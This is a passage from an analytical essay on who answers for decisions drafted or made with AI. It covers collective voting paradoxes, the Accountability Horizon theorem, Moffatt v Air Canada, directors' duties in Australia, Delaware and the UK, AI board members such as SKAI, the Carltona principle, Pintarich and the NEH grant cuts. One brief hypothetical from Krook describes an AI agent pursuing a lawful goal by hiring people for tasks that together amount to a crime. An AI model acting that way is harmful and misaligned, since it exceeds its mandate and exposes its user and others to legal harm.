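| Trustee B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Trustee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the trustees vote on each condition separately, the draft passes every test by two votes to one, and the board adopts a policy that all three reject. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, note that holding individuals responsible for such a choice is problematic. Under the principle they use, someone is responsible only if they had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did, and no trustee had one. Trustee A could have blocked the draft by voting that it was unaffordable, but only because B voted the same way, and A did not believe it was unaffordable.

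The principle is too strict to be a general test for blame. If all three trustees had corruptly voted to give a friend a grant, none of them could have stopped it alone, but it would be absurd to excuse them all. The case of the trustees in the table is harder because they were sincere. The fault seems to lie in the procedure, since a single vote on the whole draft would have defeated it three to none. Jiang and Naumov say that someone who could have ensured that somebody was responsible, but did not, has "second-order" responsibility. On this view, whoever decided to hold three separate votes, probably the chair, should answer for the result.

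An AI system could produce the same result without a vote. If it collected the trustees' comments on each condition and wrote up the majority view on each, its draft would recommend the policy and read like a consensus.

Making decisions in sequence does not always prevent a responsibility gap. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov discuss American states where a death row prisoner can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot grant clemency. But the board could not have guaranteed it either, since the governor might have refused. So by their principle neither is responsible for the execution of an innocent person. A charity has the same structure if a sub-committee and the full board must both approve any correction to a harmful policy.

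### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem that some arrangements of people and AI agents make it impossible to allocate responsibility properly. Their model divides responsibility for each type of outcome into shares among the people and the AI agents, and they require the division to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: only those who causally affected the outcome have a share.
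- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share is larger than the probability that they could assign to the outcome, given their action and what they knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is larger than some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to one.

The theorem covers feedback loops with at least one human and one AI agent. For each AI agent, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between zero and one. The first is roughly how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The lowest such product in the loops is *c*. They argue that nobody in a loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − *c*. The foreseeability bound then limits the sum of *n* members' shares to *n*(1 − *c*). Completeness fails if this limit is less than one, which happens when *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. They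 call this threshold the Accountability Horizon.

For one official and one AI agent, the threshold is 0.5. If the two numbers are 0.8 and 0.75, then *c* is 0.6 and each can have a share of at most 0.4, which leaves a fifth of the responsibility unassigned. More auditing would not help unless it reduced the AI's autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the model on 3,000 randomly generated collectives and found the predicted threshold every time. They note that this checks the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real organisations.

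One of the paper's examples resembles a board working from an AI draft. Twenty elected officials and staff use four AI systems, including one that drafts policy, and review all the outputs before acting. The systems receive no feedback during the decision, so there is no loop and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the systems are.

Drafting often does involve a loop in which an officer comments on a draft, the AI revises it and the officer comments again. But if the officer approves each version, the AI has little scope to act without approval, and *c* is probably low. The proof also concerns outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, whereas a board that can reject the draft affects whether there is a policy at all. The theorem is more relevant to AI agents that keep adjusting the grant rules in response to officers' decisions without returning to the board.

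The axioms fit a board poorly in any case. Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided among people, but seven trustees can each owe a full explanation, and courts sometimes make each of several defendants liable for the whole of a loss. The foreseeability bound is stranger. Suppose a driver knowingly runs a red light, with a one in ten chance of hitting someone, and hits someone. Under this axiom the driver's share is at most a tenth, and the rest is unassigned even though no AI is involved. Most people would say the driver is entirely responsible.

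The proof also seems wrong to infer that people who cannot predict an AI's choices must give its harmful results a low probability. A director may have no idea which clauses a chatbot will write, yet be almost certain that cutting the budget by a fifth will leave some families without help.

Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility result no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. This is a large concession, because the law already treats a company as a single actor and boards decide collectively. At most, the theorem shows that responsibility is difficult to divide among individuals.

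### Sceptics about the gap

Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are common or particularly troubling. He defines one as a case where an autonomous system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it does. In his example, an engineer sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what the vehicle would do, but she is plainly to blame because she was negligent. So if gaps exist, they arise only when people have taken due care and meant no harm. Königs complains that those who worry about gaps have not specified when this happens.

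This also weakens the argument from incentives. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can escape blame will take less care. Königs replies that people who take less care do not escape blame, because the responsibility gap never applied to them. This is convincing, but it assumes that everyone knows what due care is. Other sceptics compare AI failures to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have established standards for bridges, whereas the standard of reasonable care for AI is still in dispute. Due care is clearer for boards than for AI developers, because the duty to read and question a proposal existed long before chatbots.

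Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that a harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators. For them, the real problem is machines that carry an unacceptable level of risk.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects to the milder position that gaps exist but need not worry anyone. He thinks this makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute seems to be largely about the word "gap". Königs calls any case that meets his two conditions a gap, whether or not anyone ought to be responsible. He says that if the definition required that somebody ought to be responsible, he would deny that gaps exist.

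The sceptics are probably right about most AI drafts, because a board that adopts a harmful policy has usually either been careless or made a reasonable mistake. If the mistake was reasonable, there may be nobody to blame, as was often the case before AI, but the board still has to explain the policy and put it right. Kiener (2022) asks whether people could bridge a responsibility gap "at will". A board cannot make itself blameworthy just by announcing that it takes responsibility, but it does take on a duty to answer for any text it adopts.

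### How the law assigns the loss

Courts do not have to settle any of this before ordering someone to pay. The usual example is the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after their grandmother's death in 2022. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* recounts that the answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Air Canada refused the refund.

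Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that Air Canada admitted the chatbot's information was "misleading" but pointed out that the link led to the correct information. According to McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, the airline also argued that the chatbot was legally separate from it and responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, holding that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Business Law Today adds that customers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another.

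The decision has limited authority because it comes from a tribunal, not a court. Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me* notes that the tribunal hears small claims only up to 5,000 dollars. The tribunal found the airline negligent, so the decision is not an example of liability without fault. The airline lost because the tribunal attributed the chatbot's words to it as their publisher, which left the ordinary question of whether it had taken reasonable care. A charity that publishes a chatbot's text as its own policy would find it even harder to disown the words.

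California has legislated against a similar defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, which was enacted in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to somebody else's fault. So the statute does not make users liable for everything an AI system does, and a defendant could still present something like Matthias's argument as a point about foreseeability.

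The gap is harder to close in criminal law, where many offences require intent. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who gives an AI agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by hiring people online for tasks that together amount to a crime. The user did not intend a crime, the hired people may not know they are taking part in one, and the law does not recognise an AI as having a guilty mind. Krook proposes, among other reforms, strict liability for risks that are common knowledge, so that prosecutors would not have to prove intent. A court could then convict someone, but that person might have done little wrong.

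Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough by themselves. Compensation would help the student who lost her room, but an insurer could pay it without anyone at the charity finding out why the policy excluded her or changing the clause.

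## Company boards: who may decide and what directors may rely on

Company law tries to ensure that somebody thinks about a decision before the company makes it, which making the company pay for harm does not ensure. It does this by limiting who may exercise a company's powers and how far directors may rely on other people's work. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, examined how these rules apply to AI in a lecture on Australian law, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The lecture is not legally binding, and he left many of his questions open because they might come before him in court. But the wording of Australia's Corporations Act settles several of them.

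Suppose the board of an Australian freight company has to decide whether to buy a smaller rival. The finance manager asks an AI system to value the rival and write a recommendation, and the directors receive the result as a ten-page paper a few days before they meet.

### Who may be a director

Section 201B of the Act allows only an individual aged at least 18 to become a director. The freight company therefore cannot appoint the AI system to its board, but the section does not stop a human director from using AI.

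Australian law also treats some people as directors even though nobody appointed them. A shadow director is a person whose instructions or wishes the board habitually follows, such as a controlling shareholder. A parent company can be one too, because the law counts a company as a person. Bell concludes that an AI system cannot be a shadow director, however closely the board follows it, because it is not a legal person. He asks whether this fits the rule's purpose of reaching anyone with real influence over a company's affairs.

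Extending the shadow director rule to AI would probably achieve little, because directors who habitually follow an AI already risk breaching their own duties. The AI's vendor is a legal person, so it might be a shadow director if its product in effect ran the board. The vendor would presumably argue that it had only sold advice and that the rule is not aimed at professional advisers.

### Delegating a power

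Section 198D lets directors delegate any of their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person", unless the company's constitution provides otherwise. An AI system is none of these, so the board could not validly resolve, for example, that the system may buy any rival worth less than five million dollars.

The board could give that power to the finance manager, who might then use the AI to exercise it. Section 190 makes each director responsible for how the manager uses the power, as if the directors had used it themselves. To avoid this responsibility, a director must have believed on reasonable grounds that the manager would act in line with directors' duties and was reliable and competent in relation to the power. The director must also have formed the belief about reliability and competence in good faith, after making proper inquiries if the circumstances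 called for them.

Bell asks whether the manager has to be competent at the task, at using AI, or at both. The best answer seems to be both, because someone who can value a company but cannot tell when an AI has invented a sale price cannot reliably use AI to value companies.

He also asks whether the arrangement becomes a delegation to the AI, which the Act does not permit, if the manager merely passes on the AI's choices. The answer may make little difference to the directors. If they knew that the manager approved every recommendation within a minute, they had no reasonable grounds for thinking the manager competent, so section 190 would not protect them even if the delegation was to the manager.

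Companies have long let software reorder stock or set prices, and few lawyers would call each order or price change an invalid delegation. The natural explanation is that people chose a rule and the software applies it, but this becomes less convincing as an AI agent gains more choice about what to buy and why.

### Relying on information and advice

A board that relies on the finance manager's paper keeps the power to decide. If someone later accuses the directors of carelessness, their reliance may be presumed reasonable under section 189 unless the accuser proves otherwise. The presumption covers information or advice from an employee whom the director reasonably believes to be reliable and competent, a professional adviser or expert, another director acting within their authority, or a board committee on which the director did not serve. The director must have relied on the information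 or advice in good faith and after independently assessing it.

A director who asks a chatbot about the takeover the night before the meeting gets no presumption that relying on its answer was reasonable, because a chatbot is none of these people. A court could still find the reliance reasonable, but it would decide on the facts, such as whether the director checked the answer.

The finance manager is an employee, so the presumption could cover the paper. But the presumption applies only if the employee gave or prepared the information, and Bell thinks the director's belief in the employee's competence may have to include competence in using AI responsibly.

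The requirement of independent assessment is harder to meet. Bell asks how directors can assess AI advice when they may be unable to find out what data or reasoning it is based on. The answer seems to depend on what the advice contains. If it only gives the rival's value as 40 million dollars, the directors have nothing to assess. But if it derives that figure from the rival's profits, a growth rate and the sale prices of three similar companies, they can check that the three sales happened and ask whether the growth rate is plausible. They would test a human valuer's report in the same way, without access to the valuer's thoughts.

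The general law also protects reliance on management. In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court of Australia confirmed that directors may rely on management's information and advice without verifying it, unless they know, or would know if they took ordinary care, of facts that undermine it. It is unclear whether the use of AI to write a board paper is such a fact. Bell argues that directors who trust a delegate's use of AI would have to justify that trust in light of AI's known tendency to fabricate, flatter and sound confident. If the same is true of reliance, a director who knows that AI wrote a paper has more to justify than one who does not, so directors have a reason not to ask whether AI wrote it.

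Bell would remove this temptation by having management tell the board about its use of AI. Courts are also unlikely to reward directors for avoiding the question. In *Daniels v Anderson* (1995), the New South Wales Court of Appeal adopted the American principle that directors may not "shut their eyes to corporate misconduct" and then claim they had no duty to look.

### Reading what one approves

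*ASIC v Healey* (2011) established how closely directors must examine a document that others have prepared. Directors of the Centro shopping-centre group had approved accounts that classified well over a billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. Justice John Middleton accepted that directors need not have infinite knowledge and may leave the preparation of accounts to others. But he held that each director must take "a diligent and intelligent interest" in the information available, understand it, and enquire further where necessary. He found that the directors had breached their duty because they should have noticed the error themselves. The result would presumably have been the same if an AI had prepared the accounts.

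In *Bekier*, Lee applied the same standard to a casino company. The corporate regulator, ASIC, sued directors and executives of The Star Entertainment Group over money-laundering risks, including the company's dealings with Suncity, a business that brought gamblers to the casino. Lee found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties, but cleared the seven non-executive directors, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). The court later ordered the two executives to pay A$700,000 and A$400,000 and banned them from managing companies for six and seven years, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). Both have appealed.

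AI was not at issue in the case but came up because the non-executive directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) notes that some critical papers had arrived only minutes beforehand. Lee had some sympathy, comparing the modern board pack to "an electronic publishing project" (quoted in the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *AI and board reporting*). But he held that boards can control what they receive, so volume is no excuse.

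Lee thought AI could relieve some of the overload, provided boards adopted formal policies on its use rather than simply tolerating directors using it privately. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* quotes his conclusion that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment".

Lawyers have read these remarks differently. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) reads them as accepting and even encouraging the use of AI. Seah and Marazita, of the law firm Wotton Kearney, call them "cautionary, not promotional" and note that they are obiter, so the decision did not depend on them and later courts need not follow them. Both readings have some basis, since Lee approved of AI as a supplement to reading board papers but rejected it as a substitute. Maddocks suspects that Lee was partly influenced by current models' weakness at reasoning and judgement. That view of the models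 already looks dated, but the rule does not depend on it, because the Act places the duty on the director however good the summary is.

Sharry and colleagues describe this duty of care as personal and non-delegable. That is compatible with section 198D, because directors who delegate a power must still take care in doing so.

The non-executive directors won even though Lee was unimpressed by how little they had questioned management. ASIC had not shown that the information they received would have made a prudent director suspicious. A case about an AI summary might be decided on the same point. Suppose page 212 of the freight company's board pack shows that the rival's biggest customer is leaving, and an AI summary omits this. A director who read only the summary could be liable, because reading the pack would have revealed the problem. If management had left the fact out of the pack as well,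 reading only the summary would probably have made no difference.

### The business judgment rule

Courts are reluctant to second-guess commercial decisions that turn out badly. Section 180(2) treats directors as having met their duty of care if they made a business judgement in good faith and for a proper purpose, and had no material personal interest in it. They must also have informed themselves to the extent they reasonably believed appropriate, and rationally believed the judgement was in the company's best interests. On current authority, the directors must prove all of this.

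The business judgement rule protects a director only if they made a judgement, which the court in *ASIC v Rich* (2009) took to require a conscious decision to act or not to act. Bekier invoked the rule to defend his handling of the gambling businesses. Mallesons explains that he failed because, on his own evidence, he had not considered the matter. A director who votes for the takeover only because the AI recommended it would probably fail for a similar reason. Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that the rule could protect a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation.

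The test is otherwise easy to meet, because a belief is rational if some arguable reasoning supports it, even if a court finds that reasoning unconvincing. The belief must be the director's own, but a director can adopt reasons that came from another person or an AI. Suppose the AI's output cites savings from the two companies' overlapping delivery routes, and a director considers whether those savings are realistic and decides that they are. That director seems to have a rational belief. The same applies if the finance manager used the AI, because the section concerns what the directors themselves knew and believed.

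### Delaware and the United Kingdom

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141 of the state's General Corporation Law puts each company under the direction of a board and requires every director to be a natural person. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, its officers and employees, or outside experts the company selected with reasonable care. Unlike the Australian presumption, it does not expressly require an independent assessment, so directors who trusted the finance manager's paper might have an easier defense in Delaware. A chatbot would still not count as an expert, because the expert has to be a person.

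In Delaware, the business judgment rule is a presumption in the directors' favour. Will (2026), a Delaware judge, says in her lecture *Back to Basics* that the rule is "not a license for directors to be sloppy or self-interested". In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), for example, the state's Supreme Court held directors grossly negligent for approving a merger after a two-hour meeting without having read the agreement. Delaware now lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, so directors who acted similarly today might not have to pay any.

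Delaware directors also have a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 decision. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, and must not knowingly ignore the problems it reports. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The lawsuit plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The freight company's directors might face a similar claim if AI agents planned its drivers' hours and no safety reports reached the board.

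But shareholders have to show bad faith, so directors who made a genuine attempt at oversight would usually avoid liability even if the system they set up worked badly. *Caremark* is also more relevant to AI in the company's operations than to a board's own use of an AI draft.

In the Delaware case *Fortis v. Krafton* (2026), a company's leader did use AI to decide what to do. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds and agreed to pay a further 250 million dollars depending on the studio's revenue. When a new game looked likely to trigger the payment, Krafton's chief executive wanted to avoid it. His legal team warned that dismissing key employees for cause would not end the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit. He turned to ChatGPT, followed nearly all its recommendations and later deleted the chats. The court held that Krafton had broken the agreement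 by dismissing the employees without valid cause and improperly taking control of the studio.

The case is a good example of why the rules on reliance favour competent human advisers, although, as Bell notes, it was not about directors' duties. The chief executive had sound advice from people who could have answered for it, but he replaced it with advice from a chatbot.

In the UK, the Companies Act requires at least one director to be a natural person. An AI could not fill the other seats because it is not a legal person. Section 173 of the Act also requires directors to exercise independent judgement. They may take advice and follow it if the final judgement is their own. In *Madoff Securities v Raven* (2013), the High Court in London said that directors breach their duty if they let a dominant colleague bamboozle or manipulate them into abandoning their responsibilities altogether. Bell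 thinks that AI, with its apparent self-confidence, could have the same effect on directors. Australia has no direct equivalent of section 173, but its directors must give matters adequate consideration and keep their discretion.

Section 173 has an exception for directors who act in a way the company's constitution authorises. Shareholders might conceivably use it to have the board follow an AI's recommendations. The directors would still owe separate duties to take reasonable care and to promote the company's success, so they could not safely follow a recommendation they could see was bad.

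### Whether directors may have to use AI

Several scholars whom Bell cites think these same rules may eventually require directors to use AI. The business judgment rule protects only informed directors, and AI has greatly increased what a board can find out, for instance about the true value of a company it wants to buy. Patrick O'Malley therefore expects courts to ask increasingly whether the board used every AI tool that could have helped. Florian Möslein thinks the duty to act on an informed basis may become a duty to obtain AI predictions. According to Natania Locke and Helen Bird, directors who refuse AI because they cannot exercise independent judgement over it may fail to act in the company's best interests.

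Bell accepts part of this argument. When a decision involves large volumes of data, he thinks directors may increasingly benefit from asking whether they have used suitable AI to check their view. But boards often decide under time pressure, and he thinks requiring them to search everything available online would be too prescriptive. He sees the main question as whether they have enough reliable information to decide.

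The wording of section 180(2) supports Bell, since directors need to inform themselves only as far as they reasonably believe appropriate. A duty to use AI is more likely to come from the general duty of care, which compares directors with a reasonable person in their position. That standard can rise as practice changes, but too few boards use AI for abstaining to look careless yet. In a 2025 PwC survey of American directors, 35% said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight work. AICD reports Canadian research in which 86% of directors said AI was not yet part of their regular discussions of strategy.

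If the duty develops, it will probably begin with narrow tasks such as searching thousands of contracts for an unusual liability, where the practical alternative is not searching at all. Directors would still have the same duty to exercise judgement. The freight company's directors could be careless either in not searching the rival's contracts with AI or in accepting the results without thinking about them.

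### AI systems with seats and titles

Some scholars predict that AI will replace boards altogether, and several organisations have already given AI systems board titles. These titles are a poor guide to the systems' actual power. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board. Vital was an observer without a vote, and it was not AI in the modern sense. But the firm's managing director said the board had agreed not to invest unless Vital corroborated the decision.

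That agreement gave an algorithm with no vote something close to a veto, although the board had imposed this limit on itself and could presumably lift it. Bell finds the agreement hard to reconcile with collective decision-making. Australian directors who made the same agreement might also breach their duty to keep their discretion.

Other systems have more modest roles. In 2024 International Holding Company, the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, appointed Aiden Insight as a board observer and described it as an active participant in boardroom conversations. That year the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales named a chatbot, Alice Ing, as an adviser to its board and said it had an IQ of 155. Lloyds Banking Group announced in 2026 that it was using an AI system in its boardroom, mainly to help executives prepare for meetings.

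Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appears to have gone further by giving an AI system a vote on its board. In October 2025 it presented the system, Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence (SKAI), to the country's president. In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund described SKAI as an independent digital board member "with voting rights" that analyses regulatory documents and the board's decisions since 2008. The government used the same phrase in *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, an account of the first board meeting in which SKAI took part.

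A 2026 draft listing document prepared by Kazakhstan's state railway company for investors in Hong Kong is more restrained. Its passage on the fund, *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes SKAI as a board member appointed "on a pilot basis" by the government, the sole shareholder, to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. The passage does not mention a vote, but this is only weak evidence that SKAI has none, because the document is mainly about the railway and describes the fund's board in passing. The description of the appointment as a pilot deserves some weight, because companies have to be more careful in a listing document than in a press release.

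SKAI seems to count as a board member. The fund's *Board of Directors* page lists seven people and SKAI, and a notice from the stock exchange KASE, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), gives the total as "eight people".

If the fund's announcement is accurate, SKAI has one vote in eight and cannot pass or block anything by itself. Under simple majority voting, its vote would affect the result only if the human members were almost evenly divided. For example, it could turn a four-to-three majority into a tie, or break a tie if one person abstained. This is less power than Vital had under its board's agreement. The government can also end any board member's term early.

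If SKAI's vote ever decided a matter, a forum could not hold SKAI to account for it in Bovens's sense. The forum could question the directors who voted the same way, but they could truthfully reply that they were a minority of the human directors. The government would then have to answer for giving SKAI a vote.

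## Public bodies: who holds the power to decide and who must give reasons

A public body needs legal authority for every power it uses, whereas a company can do almost anything the law does not forbid. That authority usually comes from a statute that names the holder of the power. A court can therefore set aside a public decision, however sensible, if the wrong person made it. In many cases it can also do so if the body gave inadequate reasons. Both rules are much older than AI, and they limit what officials can do with an AI draft.

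Suppose a statute lets the minister for agriculture compensate farmers for flood damage where the minister considers it fair. After a wet winter, 3,000 farmers apply. The ministry's AI system reads each claim, recommends an answer and drafts the letter.

### The Carltona principle and software

Someone given a power by statute must normally use it personally unless the law lets them delegate it. English councils, for example, can delegate most of their functions to a committee or an officer under the Local Government Act 1972. The Act's list of who can receive a delegated function does not include software.

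No minister could read 3,000 claims, so English law allows officials to decide on a minister's behalf. This is the Carltona principle, from the 1943 case *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*. A wartime official had requisitioned a food company's factory, and the company argued, among other things, that the head of the department had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, and that they answer to Parliament for what their officials do.

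Officials act as the minister's "alter ego", so an official's decision is legally the minister's own. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, stresses that this is not delegation. But a statute can require the minister to decide personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the former Sinn Féin leader, for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the detention order, but the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally.

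If an official's decision can count as the minister's, perhaps a computer's can too. Lord Greene's point about workload applies just as well to software. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a UK Supreme Court justice's lecture to government lawyers, suggested that AI could make countless public-sector tasks better, faster and cheaper. The minister could still answer to Parliament for the system, as for any other equipment the ministry buys.

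The statutory test is whether the minister considers compensation fair. Under Carltona, an official's view of a farmer's claim counts as the minister's view. If no official has looked at the claim, it is unclear whose view would count as the minister's. Lord Greene was also describing responsible officials, whom a minister can question, move or dismiss. Illingworth expects problems when algorithms make, or even assist with, decisions in a minister's name. Butler, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that the rule against delegation has become very permissive and asks whether it is still suitable now that algorithms are making public decisions. Courts could be permissive partly because a person still exercised the power, however junior that person was.

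The ministry may not need to extend the Carltona principle. An official could read the AI's recommendation and decide the claim, relying on the software without delegating the decision to it. Or officials could set a rule, such as paying every uninsured farmer who lost more than a tenth of a year's income, and let the software apply it. But English courts do not let a body with discretion apply a policy so rigidly that it ignores exceptional cases. A farmer whose claim does not fit the rule must be able to reach somebody who can depart from it.

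Legislation is the safest solution. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) cites a journalist's count of 29 Australian provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that let computers decide on an officer's behalf. These statutes suggest that legislators doubted the general law was enough, although they may simply have wanted certainty.

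### Pintarich and the unread letter

Without such a statute, a court may have to determine whether a computer-generated letter is a decision at all, as the Federal Court of Australia did in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The computer in that case filled in template letters and did not use AI in the modern sense.

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$821,000 was tax and A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, which the law allowed it to do in some circumstances. The request went to Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart, who had authority to cancel the full amount but wrongly believed that he could cancel no more than A$75,000.

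The two men spoke by phone in early December. According to Celantano's note, he told Pintarich that the office wanted the tax paid in full while it considered the interest. Pintarich remembered him saying that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing so that he could show it to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into the template system, which produced a letter accepting a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. The letter described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest, though it was only about A$17,000 more than the tax. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out and could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got into it.

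Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him the money, and he paid on time. The office then told him it was still considering the interest. In May 2015 it refused most of his request and demanded A$344,604.90. That August it told him it had sent the December letter in error. A year after the first refusal it agreed to cancel part of the interest, partly because the letter had led him to borrow. Pintarich asked the court to set aside that decision. He argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest when it sent the letter, and could not use it again.

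Pintarich lost by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with him that the letter's natural reading was that the lump sum would settle everything. But they held that a decision requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich until the end of January to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest. The majority took this test from a case about a refugee tribunal, where the tribunal member had certainly reached a conclusion and the dispute was about when that conclusion became final. The majority accepted that the test might not suit every issue.

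Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether Celantano was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would not be even an apparent decision, but Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest and was doing his job. Kerr saw no difference between this letter and one that an official dictates, receives back with a mistake in it, and signs without checking. Court orders bind people even when they fail to express what the judge intended, although there are procedures for correcting them.

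Kerr also thought it artificial for the office to disown one sentence of the letter while treating the rest as its decision. He predicted that the majority's test would fit fewer and fewer cases, because agencies were already using automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

Kerr objected specifically to letting an agency use evidence of what its official had been thinking to avoid being bound by its own letter. Kerr's approach would not have bound the office to every mistake, because Australian law in some circumstances lets an agency treat a legally defective decision as no decision and make it again. The office chose not to argue this.

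The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair and leave people unsure whether they could trust official letters. They thought that such cases would be rare and that an agency would usually need evidence before it could disown a letter. But the agency controls most of that evidence. Here it came mainly from the tax office's own official, Celantano, and the office won because he had not read the letter or considered the matter. In company law, the same failure counted against Matthias Bekier, the former head of the Star casino group, who lost the protection of the business judgement rule because he had not considered the matter before him.

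Generative AI makes such letters more likely. Somebody may notice a mistake in a template because it is repeated in every letter, but a chatbot can put a different promise in each one. If an official in the agriculture ministry sends out two hundred AI drafts an hour without reading them, many might not be decisions under the majority's test. A farmer whose letter promised full compensation could find that it did not commit the ministry to paying. A farmer who received a refusal might have no decision to appeal, although a court could presumably order the ministry to consider the claim properly.

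The majority's rule has some merit. The statute allowed the office to cancel this interest only if it was satisfied of certain things, and nobody had considered whether it was. If every mistaken letter counted as a decision, a software fault could cancel thousands of debts. A better way to protect Pintarich might have been to accept that there was no decision but hold the office to what its letter said. The judges raised this possibility, along with the argument that the letter had created a contract. They did not let him rely on either, because he had not raised them at trial and the office might have answered with different evidence. So the case does not settle whether someone in his position could succeed on those grounds. In October 2018, Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

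Other legal systems do not always require a decision to involve a mental process. Zußner (2026), in *Case 1*, considers how Austrian law would treat an algorithm that blocks an application for a bonus payment. The block would probably count as a formal rejection, which the applicant could appeal to an administrative court. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions affecting Individuals*, reports that Italian administrative courts have accepted automated decisions as legitimate and consistent with the constitutional principle of sound administration. The Austrian approach seems better for someone refused by a machine, because the right to appeal does not depend on whether an official thought about the case.

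### The humanities grants and ChatGPT

Sometimes people thought about the decision but had no power to make it. In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than $100 million in grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, had used ChatGPT to find grants they could label as "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They applied this label to a grant for an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

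In May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* quotes her finding that DOGE, not the NEH's chairperson, had carried them out. She ordered the government to withdraw its termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately.

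The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments* reports that the judge declared DOGE officials lacked authority even to "identify, select, or direct" the terminations. This suggests that the right official's signature may not make a decision valid if someone else actually made the selection. The ruling on authority did not depend on the use of ChatGPT, and DOGE would presumably have lost on that point even if its staff had sorted the grants by hand.

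The government argued that if anybody had classified the grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had. According to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". Air Canada received much the same answer about its chatbot, but here the answer prevented a government from avoiding constitutional limits.

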